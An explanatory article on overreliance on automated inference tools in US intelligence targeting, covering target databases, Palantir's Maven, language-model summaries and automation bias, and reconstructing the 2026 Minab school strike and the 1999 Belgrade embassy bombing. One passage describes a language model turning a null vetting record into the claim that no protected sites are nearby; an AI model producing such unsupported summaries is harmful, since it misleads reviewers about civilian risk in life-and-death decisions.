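# Overreliance on automated inference tools in intelligence targeting

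## Target databases and the tools that answer questions from them

Intelligence targeting means using stored knowledge about an adversary to choose what a military will strike. For fixed sites, such as naval bases and radar stations, this knowledge is kept in a target database, the official store of records on sites the military may strike. It contains each site's location, its function and the intelligence supporting both. Analysts can search the database record by record or use an inference tool, which is software that combines, classifies, ranks or summarises records to answer a question. Overreliance on such a tool means accepting its answer with more confidence than the underlying records warrant.

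The central case is the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. US intelligence still had the building on file as a naval facility, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times. The role of software in the strike remains in dispute. Target databases are older than automated inference tools, but any tool that answers questions about fixed sites still has to draw on something like them.

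Outsiders can read much of the American procedure, though not entirely by design. The Pentagon's targeting manual appeared online, and Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that the Pentagon gave no explanation.

### What a record holds

Suppose the site is a naval compound on a foreign coast, with piers, a barracks, storehouses and a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) calls the whole compound an installation and each part with its own function a facility. Reviewers examine each facility separately, and target lists name facilities rather than the installation. So, at least on paper, the clinic can't be listed as a target just because the compound is naval.

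The folder that analysts build for a facility draws most of its contents from the database. These are the fields that matter most here:

| Field | What it holds | A complication |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number for the site, plus a five-character suffix for the facility | One site occasionally has more than one BE number |
| Coordinates | The approximate centre of the facility | They carry the label "for reference only"; weapons use separately measured aimpoints |
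| Category code | The facility's main function | Secondary functions go into free text |
| Dates | First production and last update | A reviewer who finds the material still valid adds a "revalidated" date |
| Sources | Serial number, originator and date of each report | Some material, such as video, stays outside the database |
| Confidence | The analyst's rating of how reliable an entry is | If the analyst picks nothing, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged" |

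Any date in a target database may differ from the day someone last looked at the target. For a written entry, the "date of last information" is the day someone created or revised it. Images have their own dates, on the target graphic and in the collateral damage estimate. So an analyst who only edits the wording of a description can put this month's date above a photograph from years ago.

Even the sample folder in the standards, for an invented communications station, has something of this. The agencies finish reviewing it on 23 April 2012 with a graphic dated 5 July 2008, and one agency asks for an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic to become a "Recreation Area". It concurs all the same. (A sample only shows what its drafters thought normal. It is no evidence of what analysts do.)

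### From nomination to strike

Any command, service or supporting agency can nominate the barracks as a target. The joint force, the multi-service command running the campaign, then fills out the folder by describing what the building looks like, what it does for the enemy and what its loss would achieve, citing sources for all this, and noting any obvious risk to civilians nearby. A separate reviewer checks that the folder meets the standard. If it does, the barracks becomes a candidate target.

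The next step is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The joint force sends its request to the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. Each agency votes within its own speciality to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency with no intelligence of its own on the site must abstain and give that as the reason. The vote covers nine elements, including location, function and sourcing. The age of the newest image is not one of them, though an agency could presumably raise it under sourcing. The agencies normally get ten working days for a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours or less for an expedited request.

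Commanders can skip vetting, and the official wording on this has loosened. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to forgo it but added that "this approach is not recommended". In their doctrine on joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) described vetting as "an optional process" for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use. They also warned that vetting everything would strain the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. An April 2026 revision, which is not public but which Bloomberg reviewed, keeps vetting optional, according to the report in the Los Angeles Times. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip the step for attacks planned for a campaign's opening day.

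The argument from capacity has some merit, since 20 careful reviews are probably worth more than 500 hurried ones. But the commander has to pick out the doubtful targets before the review that would reveal the doubt. A stale record, one that was once correct but no longer matches the site, looks the same as a current one. If the barracks closed and a school moved in, the entry would still describe a barracks.

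The next step is validation. A legal adviser recommends whether the target complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, decides. The legal adviser can correctly conclude that a naval barracks is a lawful target without having any way to know that the navy has left. A validated target goes onto the joint target list or, if there are limits on when or how to strike it, onto the restricted list.

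A separate no-strike list names protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless the sites lose their protection, as a school can if the enemy turns it into a barracks. The database behind the list, and perhaps the list itself, is incomplete by design. The 2016 standards allow for some protected places, such as residential areas, to have no database record. They also allow 30 days after vetting to propose a record for a protected site found in the process.

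Commanders' staffs then pick targets from the validated lists for a given period, rank them, match weapons to them and estimate the collateral damage. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise the joint force commander approves the ranked list and units receive their missions. Commands may adapt much of this to their circumstances, but they may not drop validation by an authorised officer or approval of the final list. In a crisis, forces may also strike targets that have gone through neither full development nor vetting. For such cases, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want forces to keep a standing list of sensitive places to avoid.

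A target can stay on a list for years, so there are rules for keeping it current. Each command sets an age limit for the intelligence on a target. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again and the command has revalidated it. Before then, the agencies vet a target again only if somebody has observed a significant change in what the site does, so an unobserved change does not prompt a new vetting. In ordinary planning, analysts recheck the graphics every five years; before a crisis operation, they should recheck the relevant ones as fast as they can.

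### MIDB and its late replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the American target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates back to the 1980s, and people often have to type in updates by hand. It holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a single error can affect both.

Only the organisation formally responsible for a record in the controlled core of the database can change it, so anyone else who finds an error has to send that organisation a data change request. Analysts do not always record their observations where such a request would start. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that at least two systems in which analysts enter remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the official database.

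The same report gives some figures for how old the records get, but they all come from unnamed former officials and others with knowledge of the work, so they are best taken as indications. In the mid-2010s, some data on low-priority places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017, the agencies used new satellite images and other collection to review several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and needed more than a year to update the critical information. Both efforts began when a war looked likely or was already under way, which is an understandable way to allocate analysts' time but leaves old data in place for areas where no war seems likely.

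*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found MIDB "unable to meet current needs". It lacked the capacity to store everything that forces needed, relied heavily on manual updating, and could not use machine learning or automation. Because hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems connected to MIDB, replacing it would mean modernising a number of those as well. DIA planned no significant upgrade of MIDB in the meantime. The audit was mainly about how DIA consulted the future users of the replacement. It did not measure how many records were wrong, and no figure for that is public.

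MIDB's replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then DIA's director, complained to FedTech (2019) that large data sets "don't talk to one another" and promised a "scouting report" with daily updates. The plans GAO described include taking in data automatically, detecting anomalies, and using publicly available information of a kind MIDB does not contain. Such information matters for schools, which tend to appear on public maps.

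The schedule slipped. Ashley wanted a first working version within three years, preferably two, Inside Defense reported. Development began in 2018. Some years later, Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reported that the head of the programme office still expected full capability in early 2026, when MIDB would retire. By June 2026 both systems were running side by side, the changeover was years late, and authoritative targeting data still came from MIDB, according to the revised doctrine as Bloomberg described it in the Los Angeles Times.

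### Is there a school at this address?

An analyst can put that question to four kinds of software, which differ in how much of the answer they retrieve from storage and how much they generate.

The simplest tool is a plain lookup. The analyst enters an identifier or a pair of coordinates and gets back whatever the database contains. The software infers nothing, so a lookup is not an inference tool. The analyst draws the inferences, and they can go wrong in two ways. The analyst may rely on an entry such as "barracks" that is out of date, or may take an empty result in a search for schools as proof that no school exists, when it shows only that nobody entered one under the terms of the search.

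A second kind of software shows database entries, satellite images, reports, and the positions of ships and vehicles on one display. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Its name comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and the system has since taken over many other tasks. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems.

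On a display like this, each item is retrieved, but the match between items is inferred. Say a town register lists a school on Harbour Road, and the target database has a barracks whose reference point falls 80 metres away. These could be two buildings or one building with two descriptions, and a person or the software has to decide which. If the software merges them without flagging it, the analyst sees only a single marker labelled "barracks". Provenance, the trail from an answer back to its sources and their dates, would let her check the match. She would see that the register is from last year and the barracks entry is much older.

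The picture used in image recognition is retrieved and has a date, but the software infers its label entirely from the picture's resemblance to the labelled pictures in its training data. This makes schools hard to identify, because a school is defined by its function and the software has only shapes to go on. A long two-storey block beside a paved yard could be a school or something else. Such software usually attaches a score to its label, which is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the label is right. If the software gives a thousand buildings an 80 per cent chance of being schools, about 800 of them should be schools. Calibration on one country's schools may not carry over to another's, and even a well-calibrated score does not correct for the age of the photograph.

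The fourth kind is a language model, which can be used at either end of a search. At the front end, it turns the analyst's question into a database query. The database retrieves the records, but the model infers what to search for, and the answer rarely shows that inference. Suppose the model searches for facilities whose category code means "school". If a building has classrooms but a different main function, the classrooms would be recorded in free text and the query would miss them. The analyst would get an empty result for a slightly different question from the one she asked.

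At the back end, the model summarises the passages that the search retrieved. It infers every sentence of the summary, including the accurate ones. For example, when no agency has raised any risk to civilians, the 2016 standards prescribe the line "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting" for the folder (IC is the intelligence community). This records only that nobody submitted anything. A summary that turns it into "there are no protected sites nearby" reads better but contains a hallucination, a fluent statement that the sources do not support. When records are thin, the system should abstain, which means declining to answer because its evidence is insufficient, much as an agency with no reporting of its own must do in vetting.

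Summarising is also the use with the most direct testimony, though it is anonymous. In March 2026, a source familiar with the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that the model's main task was to sift large volumes of intelligence reports, summarise findings and bring up relevant information, while people ran the targeting process. The Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using such tools. The CBS account does not cover whether the model also writes queries to the target database.

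Any of the four can serve as a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. This relies on the person being willing to doubt the software. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong automated advice. For example, the tool labels a building a barracks, and the reviewer approves the label even though a recent photograph in the same folder shows a playground. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the tool doesn't flag a school, so the reviewer never opens the public map that shows the school by name.

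## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while pupils were inside. Anyone can trace the building's history in commercial satellite images, but it is much harder to establish how the US military came to target it, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry and nearly every account of the decisions comes from anonymous officials.

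### How the site changed

The school building was originally inside the Guard's compound. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two appears sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school also seems to have had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

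The Guard remained close to the school. Livingstone puts the school fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation. In March, the Associated Press (AP) reported that Iranian online maps showed living quarters for a Guard brigade about 165 yards away (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, AP added that some of the pupils were children of officers at the base (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). None of this makes a school a lawful target, and reviewers should have examined the building separately from the base.

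Accounts differ on how obvious the change was from above. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry spoke of clear evidence. Albergotti (2026) calls the changes subtle in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor report based on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Both descriptions may be fair. The Guard compound had a gym and a sports field, so a football pitch at its edge would not have looked out of place. Play markings and an entrance closed off from the base are harder to explain as part of a military site, but an analyst has to be looking for them to notice them.

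The school was easy to find online. Reuters described its website and years of online presence in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by The Business Standard, and Albergotti mentions that Reuters also found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. The Pentagon declined to comment on these findings.

### The 2019 remark and the later reviews

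In 2019, an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at a site listed as a Guard naval facility and wrote a note about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's June report in the Los Angeles Times.

It isn't clear how much the analyst had worked out. Bloomberg's sources said the analyst had remarked on changes at the site. According to the June report, The New York Times reported that an analyst noticed several years ago that the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. This may well be the same analyst, but the difference between the accounts matters because a linked system would only have passed on what the analyst wrote. A note that the building appeared to be a school should stop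 a strike, whereas a note that a wall had gone up would still have needed somebody to work out what the wall was for.

The same building came up for review several more times over the following years, and nobody updated the database. No public account describes those reviews. The reviewers may have missed the change, or noted it somewhere other than the database. If any of them entered a "revalidated" date, the record would have looked more current while still being wrong. The missing link between two systems can't be the whole explanation, since several people later had a chance to correct the record.

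The New York Times reported that targeting officials used images last updated seven years before, in about 2019. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising the same reporting, adds that these images did not show the school. But the commercial image with the painted walls and play markings dates from 2018, about a year earlier. Perhaps the military's picture was older than "seven years" suggests, too coarse, or too tightly cropped. Or perhaps it did show a playground and nobody recognised it. A newer photograph would have helped if the old one was simply out of date, but people who had misread the old one could have misread a new one too.

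### The opening day

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, negotiations had collapsed shortly before, and staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations against Iran, had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The attack then hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

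At the normal pace of vetting, 1,000 targets would make 50 batches of ten working days each. Many of the targets probably needed no new vetting, because much of such a list is old. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab complex had likely been on a list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. They also described a last look by human reviewers in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 50 people had shared the list, each would have had 20 targets and, at 20 minutes per target, would have finished in under seven hours. These numbers are only an illustration, because the real ones are not public. Reviewers could therefore have taken a last look at every target, even in a hurry. But 20 minutes is about enough time to confirm that a folder is in order, and probably too little to discover that the navy moved out ten years ago.

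The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list of priorities. The Minab site, its classification still uncorrected, went into Maven with the other candidates and, according to people involved in the inquiry, came out as a recommended target for the first day. They did not make clear whether the software made that recommendation or planners did with its help. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, and with Maven much of the work took several minutes. That figure covers work such as sorting candidates by how well they serve the aims of the operation, and does not measure how long anyone spent checking that a record was true.

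Two Tomahawks struck the school building and its grounds. AP counted at least five other damaged buildings in the Guard compound, and Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres that included the destroyed school. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to an AP report published by NHPR, *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). The pattern of damage suggests that planners went through the compound building by building and listed the school as a military building. This is an inference, since no target list is public.

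### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200, while the number of children barely varies. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a newsletter by Shalev (2026), includes two counts that give some detail. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician (which adds up to 155). UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old.

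Other Iranian officials and state media give higher figures. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, and *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats a figure from the Iranian state channel Press TV. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, attributes a lower total to Iranian officials as well.

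| Dead | Children | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 150 | About 120 | Iranian officials | The Straits Times |
| More than 150 | At least 123 | No source given | Los Angeles Times, September |
| 156 | 120 | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| 157 | 123 | UN investigators | Shalev |
| 168 | 123, aged 7 to 12 | Press TV | Sputnik |
| At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Livingstone |
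| At least 175 | Most of the dead | Iran's UN ambassador, in March | The Independent |
| Nearly 200 | About 120 | No source given | Los Angeles Times, June |

The counts of 156 and 157 deserve the most weight, and a rough cross-check supports them. AP reports that the UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, this one and another on the city of Lamerd, where it gives 22 dead. That leaves 156 for Minab. However, the check relies on all 22 in Lamerd having died, and Reuters describes them as killed or injured.

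### What the inquiry reportedly found

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to officials involved in the inquiry, and by early March a preliminary review had concluded that it probably was. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, ordered a full investigation and assigned it to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted the results in April. Five months later, officials described the work as nearly complete, while the Pentagon maintained that the incident was still under investigation. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered the pressure from Congress in July. In November, Sputnik reported, Iran began legal proceedings in the US and four European countries. As of December 2026, there was still no sign of a published report.

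By early July, the DIA had not begun a separate review that might have helped. The agency almost always reviews all the available intelligence after a notable strike. Centcom had not ordered such a review, according to CNN's sources as relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon remembered the DIA's assessment of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which had contradicted the President.

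The findings are public only through officials who described them to Bloomberg for a reconstruction published in September. The details here come from outlets that relayed the reconstruction, of which the Los Angeles Times gave the longest account. The officials described smaller decisions that added up and several missed chances to stop the strike, and said they could not share everything.

The New Indian Express relays a finding that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through every stage of review, by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Each stage may have adopted the judgement of the one before rather than checking it independently. It is unclear from the relayed accounts whether "high confidence" was a rating in the database or the investigators' description of how people felt.

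The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the artificial intelligence in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has explained why they expected this, and Palantir denies that finding such deficiencies is its job. If people looked less closely because no warning appeared, this was an omission error. But the published accounts do not connect these personnel to the Minab target, so the people who handled its folder may not have expected Maven to flag such problems.

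The strike also followed cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian harm. The Pentagon launched its programme for this in 2022 and ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory, though they had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. There seems at least a decent chance that it would have, since a review includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and the school had its own website.

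CNN's sources also alleged that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran, for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. This is hard to reconcile with the account in which confidence was high at every stage. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings were general, such as "many of these records are old", and nobody applied them to this site, but not if somebody warned about Minab by name.

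According to Reuters, the UN mission's report states that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. That intelligence would be a recent report about a person, whereas the American officials describe an old record about a building. Both accounts could be true if the record made the report about the commander believable. The two accounts have not been reconciled, though the officials' is so far more detailed.

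### People or software

Albergotti's Semafor report appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, when many critics were already blaming artificial intelligence. His sources blamed people instead, saying that analysts had missed the changes in the images and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. On this view, software would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it can process far more material than an analyst can, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

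Much of this explanation is right. All later reporting on the 2019 remark and the fruitless reviews supports it, as does a complaint from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

Albergotti's sources only weakly support the word "not" in his headline. They spoke before the investigating general had submitted anything, and much of what they said described normal practice rather than what people at Centcom did with Maven that week. They said the complex "would have been" a certain type of target and that reviewers "would have" looked it over. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September had worked on the inquiry, and they listed overreliance on the software among the causes. They are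 also anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their summary with the report, but they were much better placed than Albergotti's sources to know how Centcom's staff behaved.

According to Albergotti's military experts, a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the target for further checks with image-recognition software, which can compare old and new satellite pictures. Bloomberg's officials said some staff expected the software to flag the anomalies. If both descriptions hold for Minab, those staff were waiting for a warning from software that would have compared the pictures only after a person became suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for this site.

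Shanahan seems to hold both views. In Albergotti's report, he warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". He later said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Without the software

If Centcom had planned the same opening day without Maven, the database would still have listed a Guard facility, the 2019 remark would still have been stuck in a separate tool, and the reviewers would still have had the same outdated imagery. People had looked at the building several times since 2019 without correcting the record, and the Pentagon made Maven a cornerstone of its operations only in the past year. At least some of those failures therefore probably had little to do with the software, and a strike on the school was possible without it.

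The strongest argument that Maven made the strike more likely is about volume. If staff had needed hours for each piece of work that Maven reduced to minutes, they might not have had more than 1,000 targets ready in a few days, and a shorter list might have left Minab out. But the Guard's navy was a priority, so Minab might have been on a shorter list too. The administration set the deadline, and Maven contributed to the outcome by making that deadline easier to meet, which is different from giving a wrong answer.

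Maven's effect on attention is harder to judge. Staff who expect a system to warn them have less reason to look for problems themselves. Without Maven, they would not have expected such warnings, but they would have been busier, with more folders to assemble by hand before the same deadline. No public account describes what they would have checked without it.

Some targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg in June that an automated comparison of the target list with public maps might well have flagged the school, and Palantir has reportedly since added checks on the underlying intelligence. This is the strongest part of the Semafor argument, but it applies only to a tool that someone has set to look for schools. Centcom was already using Maven in February, and the strike went ahead even though the school could be found online.

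On the present evidence, the outdated record was the main cause of the strike and could have led to it without any software. Overreliance on Maven is another plausible cause, but the only public evidence for it comes from unnamed officials.

### What is established and what is not

The claims about Minab differ a great deal in how well anyone can check them.

| Standing | Claims |
|---|---|
| Officially acknowledged | The Pentagon is investigating. Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev quotes him. He has also said that AI systems helped his staff process data while people made the decisions, according to The New Indian Express. |
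| Visible in imagery | The wall and separate entrances; the pitch, painted walls and play markings by 2018; the destroyed school and the damage to the compound beside it |
| Reported by unnamed officials | The 2019 remark and the later reviews; the high confidence; the hurried review; the expectations of Maven; the absence of the civilian-harm team; the warnings that commanders ignored |
| Unknown | What Maven displayed for the site; whether the agencies formally vetted this target; whether a language model processed anything about it |

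The first row is short because the US has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has backed this with evidence. In July, he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

Little about the strike is official, and the headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond the findings. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. Officials familiar with its inquiry named people's overreliance on AI as one factor, alongside outdated intelligence, haste and the loss of civilian-protection staff. The article itself reports most of this correctly. The New Indian Express more carefully notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack a school.

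The explanation for the strike depends partly on what Maven displayed. If the screen showed the date of the last image next to the site and a reviewer ignored it, the failure would be mostly the reviewer's. If it showed only a marker and a label, or ranked the site highly with a score that a hurried planner mistook for a judgement about the intelligence, the failure would lie more in the software's design.

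The reports agree on only one point about vetting, that Centcom looked at its targets before the war. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether Centcom started the optional vetting. Even a completed vetting might have changed nothing if the agencies had used the same record and photograph.

Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The attack hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, but the similar figures don't show that Claude picked all of them, including the school. Albergotti describes a more modest role in which Claude scans and summarises documents, and the source who spoke to CBS News gave a similar account. The Minab site was already in the database as a Guard facility, so finding it didn't require a language model. A model might have summarised the site's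 folder and repeated the old classification, or might never have processed it. Maven's logs could presumably show which happened, if the system kept them and the inquiry obtained them, but none of the officials has mentioned any.

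## What official inquiries found after earlier mistaken attacks

The US government has explained four earlier mistaken attacks in far more detail than it has explained Minab. The closest parallel is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the weapons also hit the building that planners had chosen, but the planners had misidentified it. The other three are the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, the Patriot missile shootdowns of allied jets in 2003 and the destruction of an Iranian airliner by USS Vincennes in 1988. In those cases, crews in the field made the decision and had between a minute and an hour to do so.

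### Belgrade: from a street address to coordinates

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit a building about 300 metres away, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which was involved in buying for the Yugoslav military.

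The official account of the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade comes mainly from two statements. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) is the explanation that Pickering, an American under secretary of state, gave the Chinese government. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (CIA, 1999) is the testimony that the CIA's director, George Tenet, gave Congress five weeks later.

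The CIA knew the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. None of the three available maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, marked the directorate. An intelligence officer therefore worked out its position from two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, which were about a mile to the east and whose addresses he could locate on the maps. He drew parallel lines from these to Bulevar Umetnosti and carried the house numbers over. Armies teach this kind of technique for finding the approximate location of a distant point. It works for addresses only if parallel streets share one numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, which was not entirely true in New Belgrade. The building he identified, on a side street, was the embassy.

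Neither statement mentions inference software. But the officer did by hand what an inference tool does, and produced coordinates, which look equally exact whether they come from a survey or a guess about house numbers.

The CIA then reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The package sent to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate.

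*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia* (Hamre, 1999) describes the approval stage from the perspective of the Pentagon, where Hamre was deputy secretary of defense. Senior officers asked whether the target was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and what else the bombs might damage, but they did not normally ask whether its location was correct. Hamre thought they would have asked if the target folder had named the method used to locate it. This is easy to say in hindsight, but it is plausible because officers who had learned the technique for land navigation would have known how approximate it was.

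The CIA did not normally assemble target packages on its own, and it had no written procedure for the officers who put this one together. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a paper for Congress, cites later reports that found this was the only target the agency selected in the 78-day campaign. Several national agencies were supposed to evaluate targets developed in Washington, but by mistake, no one outside the Defense Department examined this package further after European Command submitted it for approval.

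### The databases that should have caught the error

A wrong location does not necessarily lead to a wrong strike, because staff also check whether anything at or near the coordinates is off limits. They did so in this case, but the embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that mentioned it still listed the old address, about four miles away. The search found no protected sites, and the reviewers took this to mean that there were none.

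The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the new building. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database, much as the 2019 remark about Minab stayed in a separate tool. Satellite images showed no flag or seal. Because the embassy was not the target and the records put it miles away, nobody had a particular reason to ask where it was.

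Pickering and Tenet both stressed that the checks were less independent than they looked. The "no-hit" list, as the no-strike list was then called, had the same outdated entry as the target database because the two had not developed separately. European Command's check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst at the government's mapping agency had put into the database. The coordinates matched because both sets came from the same original error.

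In a hypothetical case where two independent checks each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. If the second check uses only a copy of the first check's source, together they still miss one in ten, even though the folder has two signatures and looks safer.

Tenet said the address was out of date because the agencies had built their databases to catalogue targets, and an embassy is not one. Maintaining the databases was unrewarding work, and often the first thing managers cut when money was short. He and Pickering both argued that a correct entry would have exposed the mistake. They were probably right, because in this case people did search the databases.

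### The officer who doubted the location

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one. He was not responsible for the target and had heard of the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing a few years earlier that the directorate's headquarters stood a block away from the chosen spot. On Tuesday 4 May, three days before the bombing, he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples, told him this and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not know that the building was already on the target list, so he had little reason to hurry.

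He returned to his office on Friday afternoon and was surprised to find that the strike was set for that night. His first contact in Naples did not answer. He reached another officer there, learned that the bomber was on its way and tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The staff in Europe later said they understood him to mean that the building, even if it was not the headquarters, was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. A remark like "that may not be the headquarters" could be understood either way. The bombs fell at 21:46 GMT, or 5:46 p.m. in Washington, so if his office was there, he had a few hours at most.

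The two official accounts differ slightly on the timing of his doubts. Pickering described him as having them early in the process, and Tenet described him as raising them very late. Both can be true, and the difficulty of getting a doubt to someone with authority explains most of what happened. He relied on phone calls to people at his own level, and neither account mentions a procedure for putting the strike on hold if someone outside the targeting team had doubts. He also suspected only that the building was the wrong one, not that it was an embassy, which was presumably less alarming to hear.

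The CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is a partly redacted October memo of questions that an internal accountability board sent to the agency's inspector general. The board asked whether a certain person had told anyone that the location was uncertain, and why someone had not told a supervisor on 7 May about a conversation suggesting that the agency had targeted the wrong building. The memo does not include answers.

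In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and gave six others punishments ranging from an oral warning to a letter of reprimand (Carter, 2000, *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*). Tenet praised the officer who had raised the alarm. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) gives the total as eight officers rather than seven, and nobody seems to have explained the difference. One CIA officer claimed in a lawsuit that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with sources who knew Belgrade at first hand (Associated Press, *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*). His lawyers said the agency had falsely blamed him and other mid-ranking and junior staff.

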